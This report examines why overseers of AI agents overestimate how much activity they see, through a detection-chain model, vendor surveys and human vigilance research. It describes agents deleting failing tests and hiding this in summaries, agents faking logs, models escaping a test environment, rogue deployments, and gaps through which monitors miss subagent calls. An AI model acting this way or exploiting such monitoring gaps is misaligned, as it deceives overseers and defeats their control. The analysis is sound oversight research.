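# Why overseers overestimate how much AI activity they can actually see

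## What does it mean to see what an AI system is doing?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it, carried out by someone who has that job. They measure its success by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and people in many fields treat it as a last safeguard. The overseer may be one person, a team or a whole organisation. In a hospital that uses AI to read head scans, a senior radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might watch for a slow decline in accuracy over thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order retraining.

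Overseers can act only on what they notice. An overseer who notices half of what goes wrong may believe they notice nine-tenths of it. To find out whether this happens with AI, and how often, we first need to define "noticing" precisely enough to measure it.

### One company, many agents

Suppose an engineer at a software company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow database query, then goes to lunch. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. This one searches the codebase, edits four files, runs the test suite, hits a failing test, edits again, and starts a second agent (a subagent) to update the documentation. The engineer returns to find a proposed change, a tidy summary, and a transcript. The transcript is the record of the run, including its instructions, actions, results, and any chain of thought,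 which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

Now suppose the agent never got the failing test to pass, but deleted it and left this out of the summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silently editing and deleting files among the risks of agents, and also describes agents whose reports conceal failures. The engineer could find the deletion by reading the transcript, but agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and a large company has many agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

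Companies therefore use monitors, which are automated systems, usually other AI models, that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, describes how this works at the companies that build the most capable models: monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers look at what the monitors flag and decide what to do. Using figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that humans read less than 0.01% of agent activity. A few dozen human readings a week could be enough if the monitors picked out the right transcripts. But the overseer now depends on several systems to see what agents do, and any of them can keep the deleted test from reaching the overseer.

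### Five stages between an act and its discovery

Before a human at the company recognises the deletion for what it is, all of the following must hold:

1. The agent is in the inventory, meaning the overseer's list of the AI systems and agents that are running.
2. The company's systems record what the agent did.
3. A person or a monitor reviews that record.
4. The reviewer or monitor flags the deletion.
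5. A human examines the flag and judges it correctly.

An agent can be missing from the inventory for mundane reasons, such as an engineer running it on a personal account to save time. The most extreme case is a rogue deployment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that, at the time, they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

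Designers can make agents log their own activity in detail, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes visibility into them as limited, partly because of the speed and scale at which they operate. Logs can also be incomplete or false. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside investigators estimated around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because the software containers the agents ran in had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had faked the logged commands and outputs.

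A complete log is useful only if someone or something reads it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes some developers that run one monitor over nearly all internal coding traffic and others that read samples, sampling the riskiest categories most heavily. Sampling leaves some transcripts unread by design, but transcripts can also go unread by accident. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, it found that the monitors missed subagent calls entirely. If the subagent in the example had deleted the test, a monitor with this gap would have missed the deletion.

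In another accident at Anthropic, a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking of dangerous biological content in contractors' chats, along with the logging that would have sent flagged chats to review. Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts to find them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Searching transcripts after the fact takes a lot of work. To find models that had reached the open internet, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and it still didn't find one January incident until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

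Even if a monitor reads the transcript, it may treat the deleted test as routine tidying and not flag it. If it does flag the transcript, a human may still never see it, because GovAI points out that later filters can discard flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person after automated filtering and summarising. That person may then close the case as a false alarm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not test the summarising and human review steps extensively, so it is unclear how much is missed at those steps.

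### Putting numbers on the chain

Say the company's agents commit 1,000 bad actions in a year, and give each stage an invented pass rate.

| Stage | Share of remaining bad actions that pass | Bad actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the inventory | 90% | 900 |
| Activity recorded | 95% | 855 |
| Record reviewed | 80% | 684 |
| Bad action flagged | 70% | 479 |
| Flag judged correctly | 90% | 431 |

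0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43

The 43% is the end-to-end detection rate, the share of all bad actions, seen or unseen, that a human correctly recognises. More than half go undetected even though every stage in the table is at 70% or higher. With five stages at 90% each, the end-to-end rate would still be only 59%.

Recall is the share of truly bad cases, among those reviewed, that the reviewer or monitor flags, so here it is 70%. Coverage is the share of a stated body of AI activity that an overseer both records and reviews, whether through people or monitors. Different coverage figures can all be true, because each depends on which activity is counted. If bad actions pass the early stages about as often as harmless ones do (which nothing guarantees), the company covers 76% of the activity of the agents on its list and 68% of the activity of all its agents. Counting only activity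 already in the logs gives 80%.

The rates can be multiplied because each applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage. The 70% is a share of 684 bad actions and does not cover the other 316, which no person or monitor ever read. Even a perfect monitor and flawless human reviewers would therefore raise detection only to 68%. The stages need not be independent, but each rate must be measured on the right cases. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which sounds like 100% recall. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this figure if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Employees might never have flagged a quietly deleted test, for example, in which case the comparison would have left it out.

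So a team can accurately report the figure for one stage and still give a false impression of the whole process. The people who run the logs report 95%, the human reviewers report 90%, and a director who hears either number may mistake it for the company's chance of catching a bad action, which is less than half of either number.

The chain also doesn't account for how long each step takes. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. This counts as a detection under the definition above, even though the agent had nearly three hours to act.

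### Feeling informed, checking and catching

Writers on AI governance often use "visibility" to refer to the early steps of oversight. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses identifiers that show which agents are involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It distinguishes visibility from explainability, which is about understanding why a system produced a particular output. Measures like these help overseers keep an inventory of agents, record their activity and review it. In ordinary talk, people use the word more broadly and blur the differences between feeling informed, performing checks and catching faults.

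An engineer returns from lunch, reads a clear summary of an AI system's work, and feels informed. The engineer then runs the test suite, which is a real check, but every test passes because the failing one is gone. Only someone who notices that the suite is one test shorter has caught the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured feeling informed, checking the work and catching faults separately, under the names perceived, behavioural and effective oversight.

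Even before AI agents existed, reviewers missed faults in the work they checked. In code review, one programmer reads another's changes before they take effect. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind, and that their main value lay in spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites this finding, which helps its case that coding agents supersede human inspection. Still, if the finding holds, a firm could truthfully report that a colleague reviewed every change, yet learn little from those reviews about how many faults got through.

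An overseer who can catch a fault also can't necessarily control the agent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access is the part that concerns seeing. A person may have full epistemic access but no way to halt the run. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

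### What would count as overestimating

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides research on overconfidence into three kinds. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, as when a student who got three quiz answers right believes they got five. Overplacement is exaggerating how much better you are than others, and overprecision is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate. Overestimation is the relevant kind for overseers, because a company may be right that its monitoring is better than its rivals' and still miss most bad actions.

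Moore and Healy report that people typically overestimate how well they did on hard tasks and tend to underestimate it on easy ones. We therefore can't assume in advance whether an overseer will overestimate or underestimate how much they can see.

A related idea is calibration, which is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A reviewer who marks 100 transcripts as harmless, with 90% confidence in each, should be wrong on about 10. If 30 turn out to be harmful, the reviewer is overconfident. But the company could still overestimate its end-to-end rate even if the reviewer were perfectly calibrated, because calibration is measured only on the transcripts that reach the reviewer.

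To show that an overseer overestimates, one needs a stated belief and a measured rate that cover the same set of actions. Suppose a company's director says it would catch nine in ten bad actions by its agents, and a careful trial across all of those agents finds that it catches 43%. The director has overestimated by 47 percentage points. If the director instead says that monitors read 80% of logged activity, and they do, that is not an overestimate, even if the company catches few bad actions. Any mistake would be made by a listener who took 80% to be the share of bad actions caught. AI developers do limit their claims in this way. Anthropic's assessment of its monitoring covers its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI reports monitoring across "most" deployment settings, as Pistillo and colleagues observe.

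A single missed incident does not show that a director overestimated how much they catch. A director who expects to catch 90% of bad actions also expects to miss 10%, so one miss is consistent with that belief. Refuting it requires knowing the share of bad actions caught, which in turn requires some estimate of how many went unnoticed. Comparing the share of companies that feel confident with the share that had an incident, as a survey might, is not enough, because neither figure measures the share of bad actions caught.

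## How far apart are companies' claims and their discoveries?

Most evidence of how well companies think they can see their AI agents comes from surveys. One of the most quoted, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), covered 418 IT and security professionals. 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, but 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent within the past year, and 41% had done so more than once.

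The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, ran the survey online in January 2026. Token Security, whose software finds and controls AI agents, paid for it and co-wrote the questionnaire, but the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the recruitment page, invited volunteers to answer about 29 questions in five minutes, with gift cards and a pair of earphones as prizes. That leaves roughly ten seconds per question, which is little time to consider how complete an inventory is.

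The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets a low bar for a discovery, which is finding at least one agent or automated workflow that security or IT had not known about. It also describes agents that arrive as a plugin, as a feature someone switches on in existing software, or as a quick script that ends up with access to several systems. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms built around language models (47%).

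The alliance said in a press release headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. Respondents had said only that they found some during the past year. An agent is no longer unknown once a security team finds it, and the 82% figure doesn't show how many others remain.

### How many confident respondents had found an unknown agent?

If both percentages refer to all 418 respondents, they are too large to describe mostly different people, so many of the respondents who were confident must also have found agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* gives the 82% as a share of "all respondents", which suggests that both percentages do refer to the full group.

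Imagine 100 respondents. 68 are confident and 32 are not, while 82 have found an unknown agent. Even if all 32 doubtful respondents are among the 82, the other 50 must be confident:

68% + 82% − 100% = 50%

So at least half of all respondents were confident and had also found an unknown agent. That is at least 50 / 68, or about 74%, of the confident group.

The 50% figure is a minimum, and the true overlap could be as high as 68% of respondents. At the low end, 74% of confident respondents and 100% of doubtful ones had found an unknown agent, so confidence would be a fairly useful sign that a company had fewer unknown agents. At the high end, every confident respondent had found one, compared with only 44% of doubtful ones. Confidence would then go with more discoveries, either because the confident companies had more unknown agents or because they searched harder. A cross-tabulation of discoveries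 by confidence would show the true overlap, but the alliance's press release and public summaries give only the totals.

The same calculation gives a much weaker result for repeated discoveries. Adding the 68% who were confident to the 41% who had found unknown agents more than once, then subtracting 100%, leaves 9% of all respondents, so as few as 13% of the confident ones may have made repeated discoveries. Someone who has been surprised several times and still feels highly confident is more likely to be overestimating what they can see than someone surprised once, but the published totals establish only a small minimum number of such people.

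### Can a company be right to feel confident and still find unknown agents?

Yes, and easily, if it has many agents. Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1.7% chance of missing from the inventory, independently of the others. The chance that the inventory lacks at least one is:

1 − 0.983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If every company were like this one, and each found whatever its inventory lacked, 82% would report a discovery even though their inventories listed more than 98% of their agents. With 20 agents per company, inventories could omit about 8% and produce the same result. These fleet sizes are realistic, since 58% of organisations in an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey put their number of agents between 1 and 100. Real inventories may be far less complete than in this example, because companies surely don't find everything they have missed. But we can't tell from the 82% figure, which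 counts a company that found one stray script the same as a company that found its inventory omitted half its agents.

In its own explanation, the alliance distinguishes operational visibility, a reasonable sense of what is running, from assurance that every agent is identified and under control. A respondent who has operational visibility may honestly report high confidence without having that assurance. The alliance still concludes that the survey shows "a mismatch between perception and reality", a stronger claim than its distinction supports.

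A discovery can even be a sign of good oversight. Suppose two companies each have ten agents missing from their inventories. One scans its systems and finds eight, while the other never looks. The first company now knows about most of its missing agents, but it counts among the 82% that made a discovery. The second counts among the companies that found nothing, along with any that had nothing to find. Treating discoveries as evidence of poor visibility would therefore wrongly rank the company that never looked above the one that scanned.

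Timing also matters, because respondents stated their confidence in January 2026 but reported discoveries from the preceding year. A security team might have found a dozen unknown agents in spring, bought scanning software in summer and had decent grounds for confidence by winter. Repeated discoveries are harder to explain this way, though regular scanning also produces them.

Some evidence supports a less charitable reading. In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that many security leaders first answer "yes" when asked whether they have visibility into agents, but that their answer changes as the conversation goes deeper. Their teams may see the approved deployments but miss experiments, staff-built automations, and coding agents on employees' own machines. This is an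 anecdote from someone who sells a remedy for the problem, but it describes a plausible way to overestimate visibility, in which leaders think of the agents they know about, correctly judge that they can see those, and take this to be an answer about all their agents.

### Confidence in permissions that companies don't enforce

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates came closer to a fair test by asking about belief and practice on the same subject. It surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents and other software, sponsored the survey and published it in August 2026. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only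 33% gave agents just the access their task required. Another 38% gave broad standing access with periodic reviews, nearly 11% gave agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

The 94% combines 48.5% who were "very confident" with 45.5% who were "somewhat confident". People may well choose "somewhat" because they know of a few problems, so it is fairer to test only the very confident. If both questions went to the whole sample, we can run the overlap sum again with the 67.3% who did not limit access to the task:

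48.5% + 67.3% − 100% = 15.8%

About a third of the very confident respondents (15.8 / 48.5) must therefore work at companies that give agents access on some looser basis. This is harder to explain away than the alliance's result, because both answers describe present arrangements and searching hard doesn't create loose permissions. A difference in timing therefore can't explain the mismatch. A respondent could still argue that an agent with a broad job needs broad access, or that the periodic reviews are strict.

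Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence, suspects that such confidence usually reflects compliance. A policy exists, employees click through a workflow and agree to it, and everyone assumes the result is secure. If he is right, companies overestimate their control over agents. But a company can give an agent too much access and still watch everything it does, so the finding is only indirect evidence about what overseers see.

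EMA's question about inventories is more directly relevant. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports that 47% of companies lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* gives the detailed answers, in which 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand, and 28% had only partial visibility. A company with eight agents can keep a good list by hand, so the share that admitted to an incomplete view is closer to 28% than to 47%.

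Only 1% of the same respondents were unsure whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, according to TechInformed. Of the rest, 65% said one had, and just over a third knew of no such action. Yet 46% could not easily and completely produce a record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. The answer was worded as "no known" action, so a company with hardly any records could choose it as truthfully as one with excellent records.

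### Do executives and practitioners answer differently?

Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, commissioned two surveys in 2026 from the research firm Apprize360. In March, 90% of 292 executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools (*AI Agents at Work 2026*). In June, only 47% of 306 senior security executives were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed (*Global CISO Insights 2026*).

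Some of the 43-point difference may well arise because general executives are complacent and security specialists know better, but the two groups also answered different questions. Okta asked the executives how confident they were in their visibility into AI *tools*. It asked the security chiefs to rate the statement "I know where my agents are", which sets a stricter standard and concerns systems that are harder to track. The samples also came from different mixes of countries, and the executives included vice presidents with authority over security.

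Okta's March survey compares executives and ordinary employees more cleanly on one point, because both groups rated how clear and accessible their organisation's AI policies were. Among executives, 65% considered the policies very clear, compared with 43% of the 492 knowledge workers. If executives misjudge how clear the rules are to their staff, they may also misjudge how well staff follow them.

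Okta itself emphasises that 52% of these workers had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, and that 24% did so regularly. It concludes that leaders "vastly underestimate" such use. But Okta didn't ask the executives to estimate it, so they gave no number to compare with the 52%. Okta also asked whether workers had *ever* done this, and recruited only workers who had used AI in the previous three months. It doesn't describe any attempt to match the workers to the executives' companies. And security staff can see a tool they haven't approved, for instance in network logs.

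Unapproved use hides some activity from overseers. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. In it, a mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app, knowing the security implications, because blocking access "doesn't work". The company's leaders may be confident about the systems they run yet have no record of this manager's chats. Still, many managers know that they cannot see everything. In the survey, 31% of decision-makers reported that their people used unapproved tools, and 25% of companies that had rolled out AI quickly reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

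Other surveys contain many such admissions, especially where the question is about a particular capability:

- In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of respondents kept a real-time inventory of agents, and 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all environments. Strata Identity commissioned this survey, with fieldwork in September and October 2025.
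- In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), for the security firm Aembit, 68% could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.
- Only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders reported full visibility into their agents in a survey by the data-security company Rubrik, which Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* covers.

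Splunk, a monitoring business owned by Cisco, published similar admissions in October 2026 from 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 85% considered visibility into hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) important, while 58% said their organisation could monitor for them effectively. This gap is between what respondents want and what they have, so it doesn't suggest overestimation. In the same survey, 38% said nobody had clearly defined responsibility for monitoring AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, adds that 62% use agents to diagnose outages but 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. The 58% may therefore be somewhat inflated. If it and the 56% both cover the whole sample, at least 14%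 of respondents claimed to monitor hallucinations effectively but couldn't measure output quality.

People thus tend to express more confidence when asked broadly about "visibility" than when asked about lists and records. One explanation is that they overestimate when a question is vague and correct themselves when it is concrete. The evidence is loose because the surveys reached different people, and there are exceptions. In Okta's March survey, 95% of executives were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, even though that is quite a specific claim. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the security firm Zenity, 16% of respondents reported high confidence in detecting threats specific to agents. But the 16% counts only people with high confidence, while Okta's 95% may include people who were just fairly confident. Where a surveyor draws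 that line can change a result by tens of points, as the split in EMA's 94% shows.

### What did Reco observe?

*The State of Agent Security 2026*, from the security vendor Reco, reports that four in five AI tools operate with no IT oversight. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, the figure comes from anonymised telemetry, which Reco's platform collects automatically, from 62 large enterprises in finance, healthcare, retail and telecommunications. Because Reco observed what these companies were running instead of asking them, the figure isn't affected by anyone's optimism or poor memory.

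"Oversight" here means that IT or security had approved the tool, whether or not they monitored it. A security team can also closely monitor a tool it never approved. Reco could count the unapproved tools only because its platform had detected them, so the companies using the platform could presumably see them too. The telemetry shows that approval lags far behind adoption. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that 79% of ordinary online business applications did have approval, so the low figure for AI doesn't just reflect companies that approve nothing.

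Reco counted tools, so its percentage doesn't measure how much AI activity overseers can see. Suppose employees at one company send 95% of their AI requests to a single approved assistant and the rest to four unapproved browser extensions. Then 80% of the company's AI tools are unapproved, but they handle only 5% of its requests. At another company, a single unapproved coding agent could do more in a day than all the approved chatbots combined.

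Some of Reco's other numbers don't come from observed use. Its finding that half of agent tools can run commands directly on a computer comes from 500 servers listed in a public registry. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to data and software, and the 62 enterprises may not have installed any of them. Reco also reports 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees in small and mid-size firms, which Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, describes as an estimate. The basis of this figure is unclear, because the telemetry that Lagonsin describes came from large enterprises.

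Reco's findings can't make up for the limits of the opinion surveys, because Reco did not report what the 62 enterprises believed about their own visibility. Its 80% and the alliance's 68% aren't comparable because they measure different things at different companies. A proper test would ask each company what share of its agents it knows about, then count that company's agents independently.

### What do sponsors and respondents gain from the answers?

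Every sponsor in this field that reports a visibility gap also sells a product meant to close it. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), on Token Security's website, presents the alliance's figures and then recommends Token's software, which finds the agents "your teams don't know about". Okta first advises readers to look for unapproved AI, and names its own discovery product for doing so. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a company executive cites another of EMA's results, that 92% were confident in their governance frameworks, and calls such confidence "a trap" that stops organisations from looking for problems.

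The sponsors influenced which questions were asked and which answers were publicised, and they would have drawn much the same conclusions however confident respondents were. None of this means that they invented numbers.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Result | Sponsor's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 68% highly confident in visibility | The perception of control is false, as Simko puts it |
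| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders, published August 2026 | 92% confident in their governance frameworks | Such confidence is "a trap", according to Cequence Security |
| Okta | 292 executives, March 2026 | 90% confident in visibility | Confidence is misplaced, according to Okta |
| Okta | 306 senior security executives, June 2026 | 47% confident they can identify all agents | Companies need to find their agents, according to Okta |
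| Rubrik | More than 1,600 IT and security leaders | 23% report full visibility | Even 23% is probably too high, as Security MEA relays |

The sponsors interpret 90% of respondents being confident as overconfidence and 47% as blindness. Probably no percentage would have led any of these companies to report that its customers see their agents well enough. Okta makes a partial exception for France and Germany, where about a third of workers had used unapproved AI and it considers executives' confidence better founded.

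Small subgroups make striking contrasts easier to find. Okta reports that German security chiefs were the most confident in their oversight of agents, even though 58% of them rated their governance in the two least mature categories. Only 26 of the 306 respondents (8.5%) were German, so that 58% is about 15 people.

Respondents' interests can bias their answers in different directions. A security chief who wants a larger budget has a reason to admit blind spots, and 39% of those in Okta's June survey named limits on budget and headcount as a barrier to securing AI. An executive who approved the agents has a reason to call them well controlled. In EMA's sample, chief information or technology officers approved production deployments at 54.5% of organisations, and security chiefs did so at 15.8%. The alliance's recruitment page promised confidentiality, which weakens the motive to impress others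 but does little to counter the wish to believe that one's own decision was sound.

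## Why do people miss the faults of machines that usually work?

Laboratory experiments can measure how many faults people catch, because the experimenter knows where every fault is, whereas surveys record only how much AI activity people believe they can see. Most experiments on how people monitor machines predate AI agents by decades and used simulated radar screens, cockpits and X-ray images. People missed faults because their attention faded over a long watch, they stopped checking a machine that had been working, they trusted the machine over other evidence, or the faults were rare.

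### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why trained, motivated radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second, and reported each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements.

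*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the National Academies Press, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent over the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored performance completely, and people improved sharply when a telephone message after an hour urged them to try harder. Knowing that the stakes were high didn't help. Mackworth told some people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, and they did no better than the rest.

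Many later experiments have reproduced the decline, typically finding that it is complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Researchers still dispute its cause. A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from ordinary movements, or may have begun to demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by computing sensitivity, written d′, from the hit rate (which is the same as recall) and the false positive rate:

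d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a watcher starts with 84% hits and 16% false positives, so d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later the rates are 69% and 7%, so d′ = 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2. The watcher can tell signals from noise as well as before, but is more reluctant to report them.

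*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows that opinion about the cause has shifted back and forth. In the 1970s, most studies attributed the decrement to a growing reluctance to report signals. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found that people often lost sensitivity too. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that this loss can be an illusion. Many modern tasks are so easy that people give hardly any false positives from the start. False positives then can't fall along with hits, so growing reluctance looks like a loss of sensitivity. Recent analyses add another cause, lapses, in which the watcher briefly stops paying attention. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the latest analyses find lapses and reluctance, but not lost sensitivity, to be robust causes.

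Lapses in attention are a particular problem for organisations that count reviews, because a person who has stopped taking in what is on the screen can still click through transcripts, and the company will record them as reviewed.

Studies of complex displays have had mixed results. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. An overseer with a demanding task may therefore miss many signals from the start and keep missing them.

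### Checking a working machine less

Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment in 1993 and described it as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. A 1992 technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the design of what appears to be the same experiment.

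In one experiment, 24 adults performed three tasks at once on a flight simulator. They steered a target with a joystick, kept fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten-minute block. The computer corrected most of them, and the person had to catch the rest. For some people, the computer corrected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

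Both groups started at a similar level. From the second block onwards, people whose computer varied in reliability did significantly better, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives average detection rates of 82% for the varying-reliability group and 33% for the constant-reliability group. When the computer stopped correcting faults altogether in the last two blocks, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

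Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that people detected the faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, no matter how reliable the computer was. People became complacent only when other work competed for their attention. The experimenters had also encouraged this by telling people to focus on steering and fuel, though they warned them that the computer was not completely reliable.

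The experiment gave people little chance to discover that they were doing badly. The pointer jumped back to the centre as soon as someone caught a fault, but if they missed it, the gauge corrected itself ten seconds after the fault began. A person who caught a third of the faults saw every success but no sign of the faults they missed.

An earlier experiment in the same technical report suggests that people notice less when the automated task is complicated. The computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and sometimes performed it slightly wrong. Afterwards, people reported noticing 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in watching the gauges and only 25% in managing fuel, the most complicated of the three. Parasuraman and colleagues considered supervision of steering and gauges "adequate", which is generous given that people reported noticing half of the deviations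 or fewer. People answered from memory, so they may have noticed some deviations and then forgotten them.

Later experiments found complacency in pilots and air traffic controllers as well as students. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from these experiments that experts are susceptible to complacency and that practice alone doesn't remove it.

### Taking the machine's word

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both forms on 80 students in a simulated flight. Some students had only gauges to watch. Others also had a computer aid that announced important readings and recommended what to do. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

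When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Missing an event because the machine didn't report it is called an error of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, in which they followed a wrong instruction, about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation.

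The same event can be both an omission error and a complacent miss. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Errors of commission are harder to explain by people looking elsewhere. The review describes people who called up the contradictory readings and still followed the machine, so telling an overseer to look at the evidence may not be enough.

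It would be wrong to conclude that the students were better off without the aid. The 59% covers only events that the aid missed. Suppose an aid announces a share *r* of all events, and people always respond to its announcements. They would then miss 41% of the remaining events, compared with 3% of all events if they had no aid. The two arrangements leave equally many misses when:

(1 − r) × 41% = 3%

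This gives r ≈ 93%. An aid that announces more than about 93% of events reduces the total number missed, even though it makes people much worse at catching the rest. With an aid that announces 80%, people would miss about 8% of all events, nearly three times as many as without it. Anyone adding a monitor to help human reviewers therefore needs to know how much it catches before assuming that the combination is an improvement.

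### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

A reliable machine's faults are also rare, and people miss a larger share of rare targets even when they have no machine to rely on. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, people caught a higher proportion of them but also gave more false positives.

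In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people did a task that resembled screening luggage, looking for tools among overlapping objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people gave up searching sooner.

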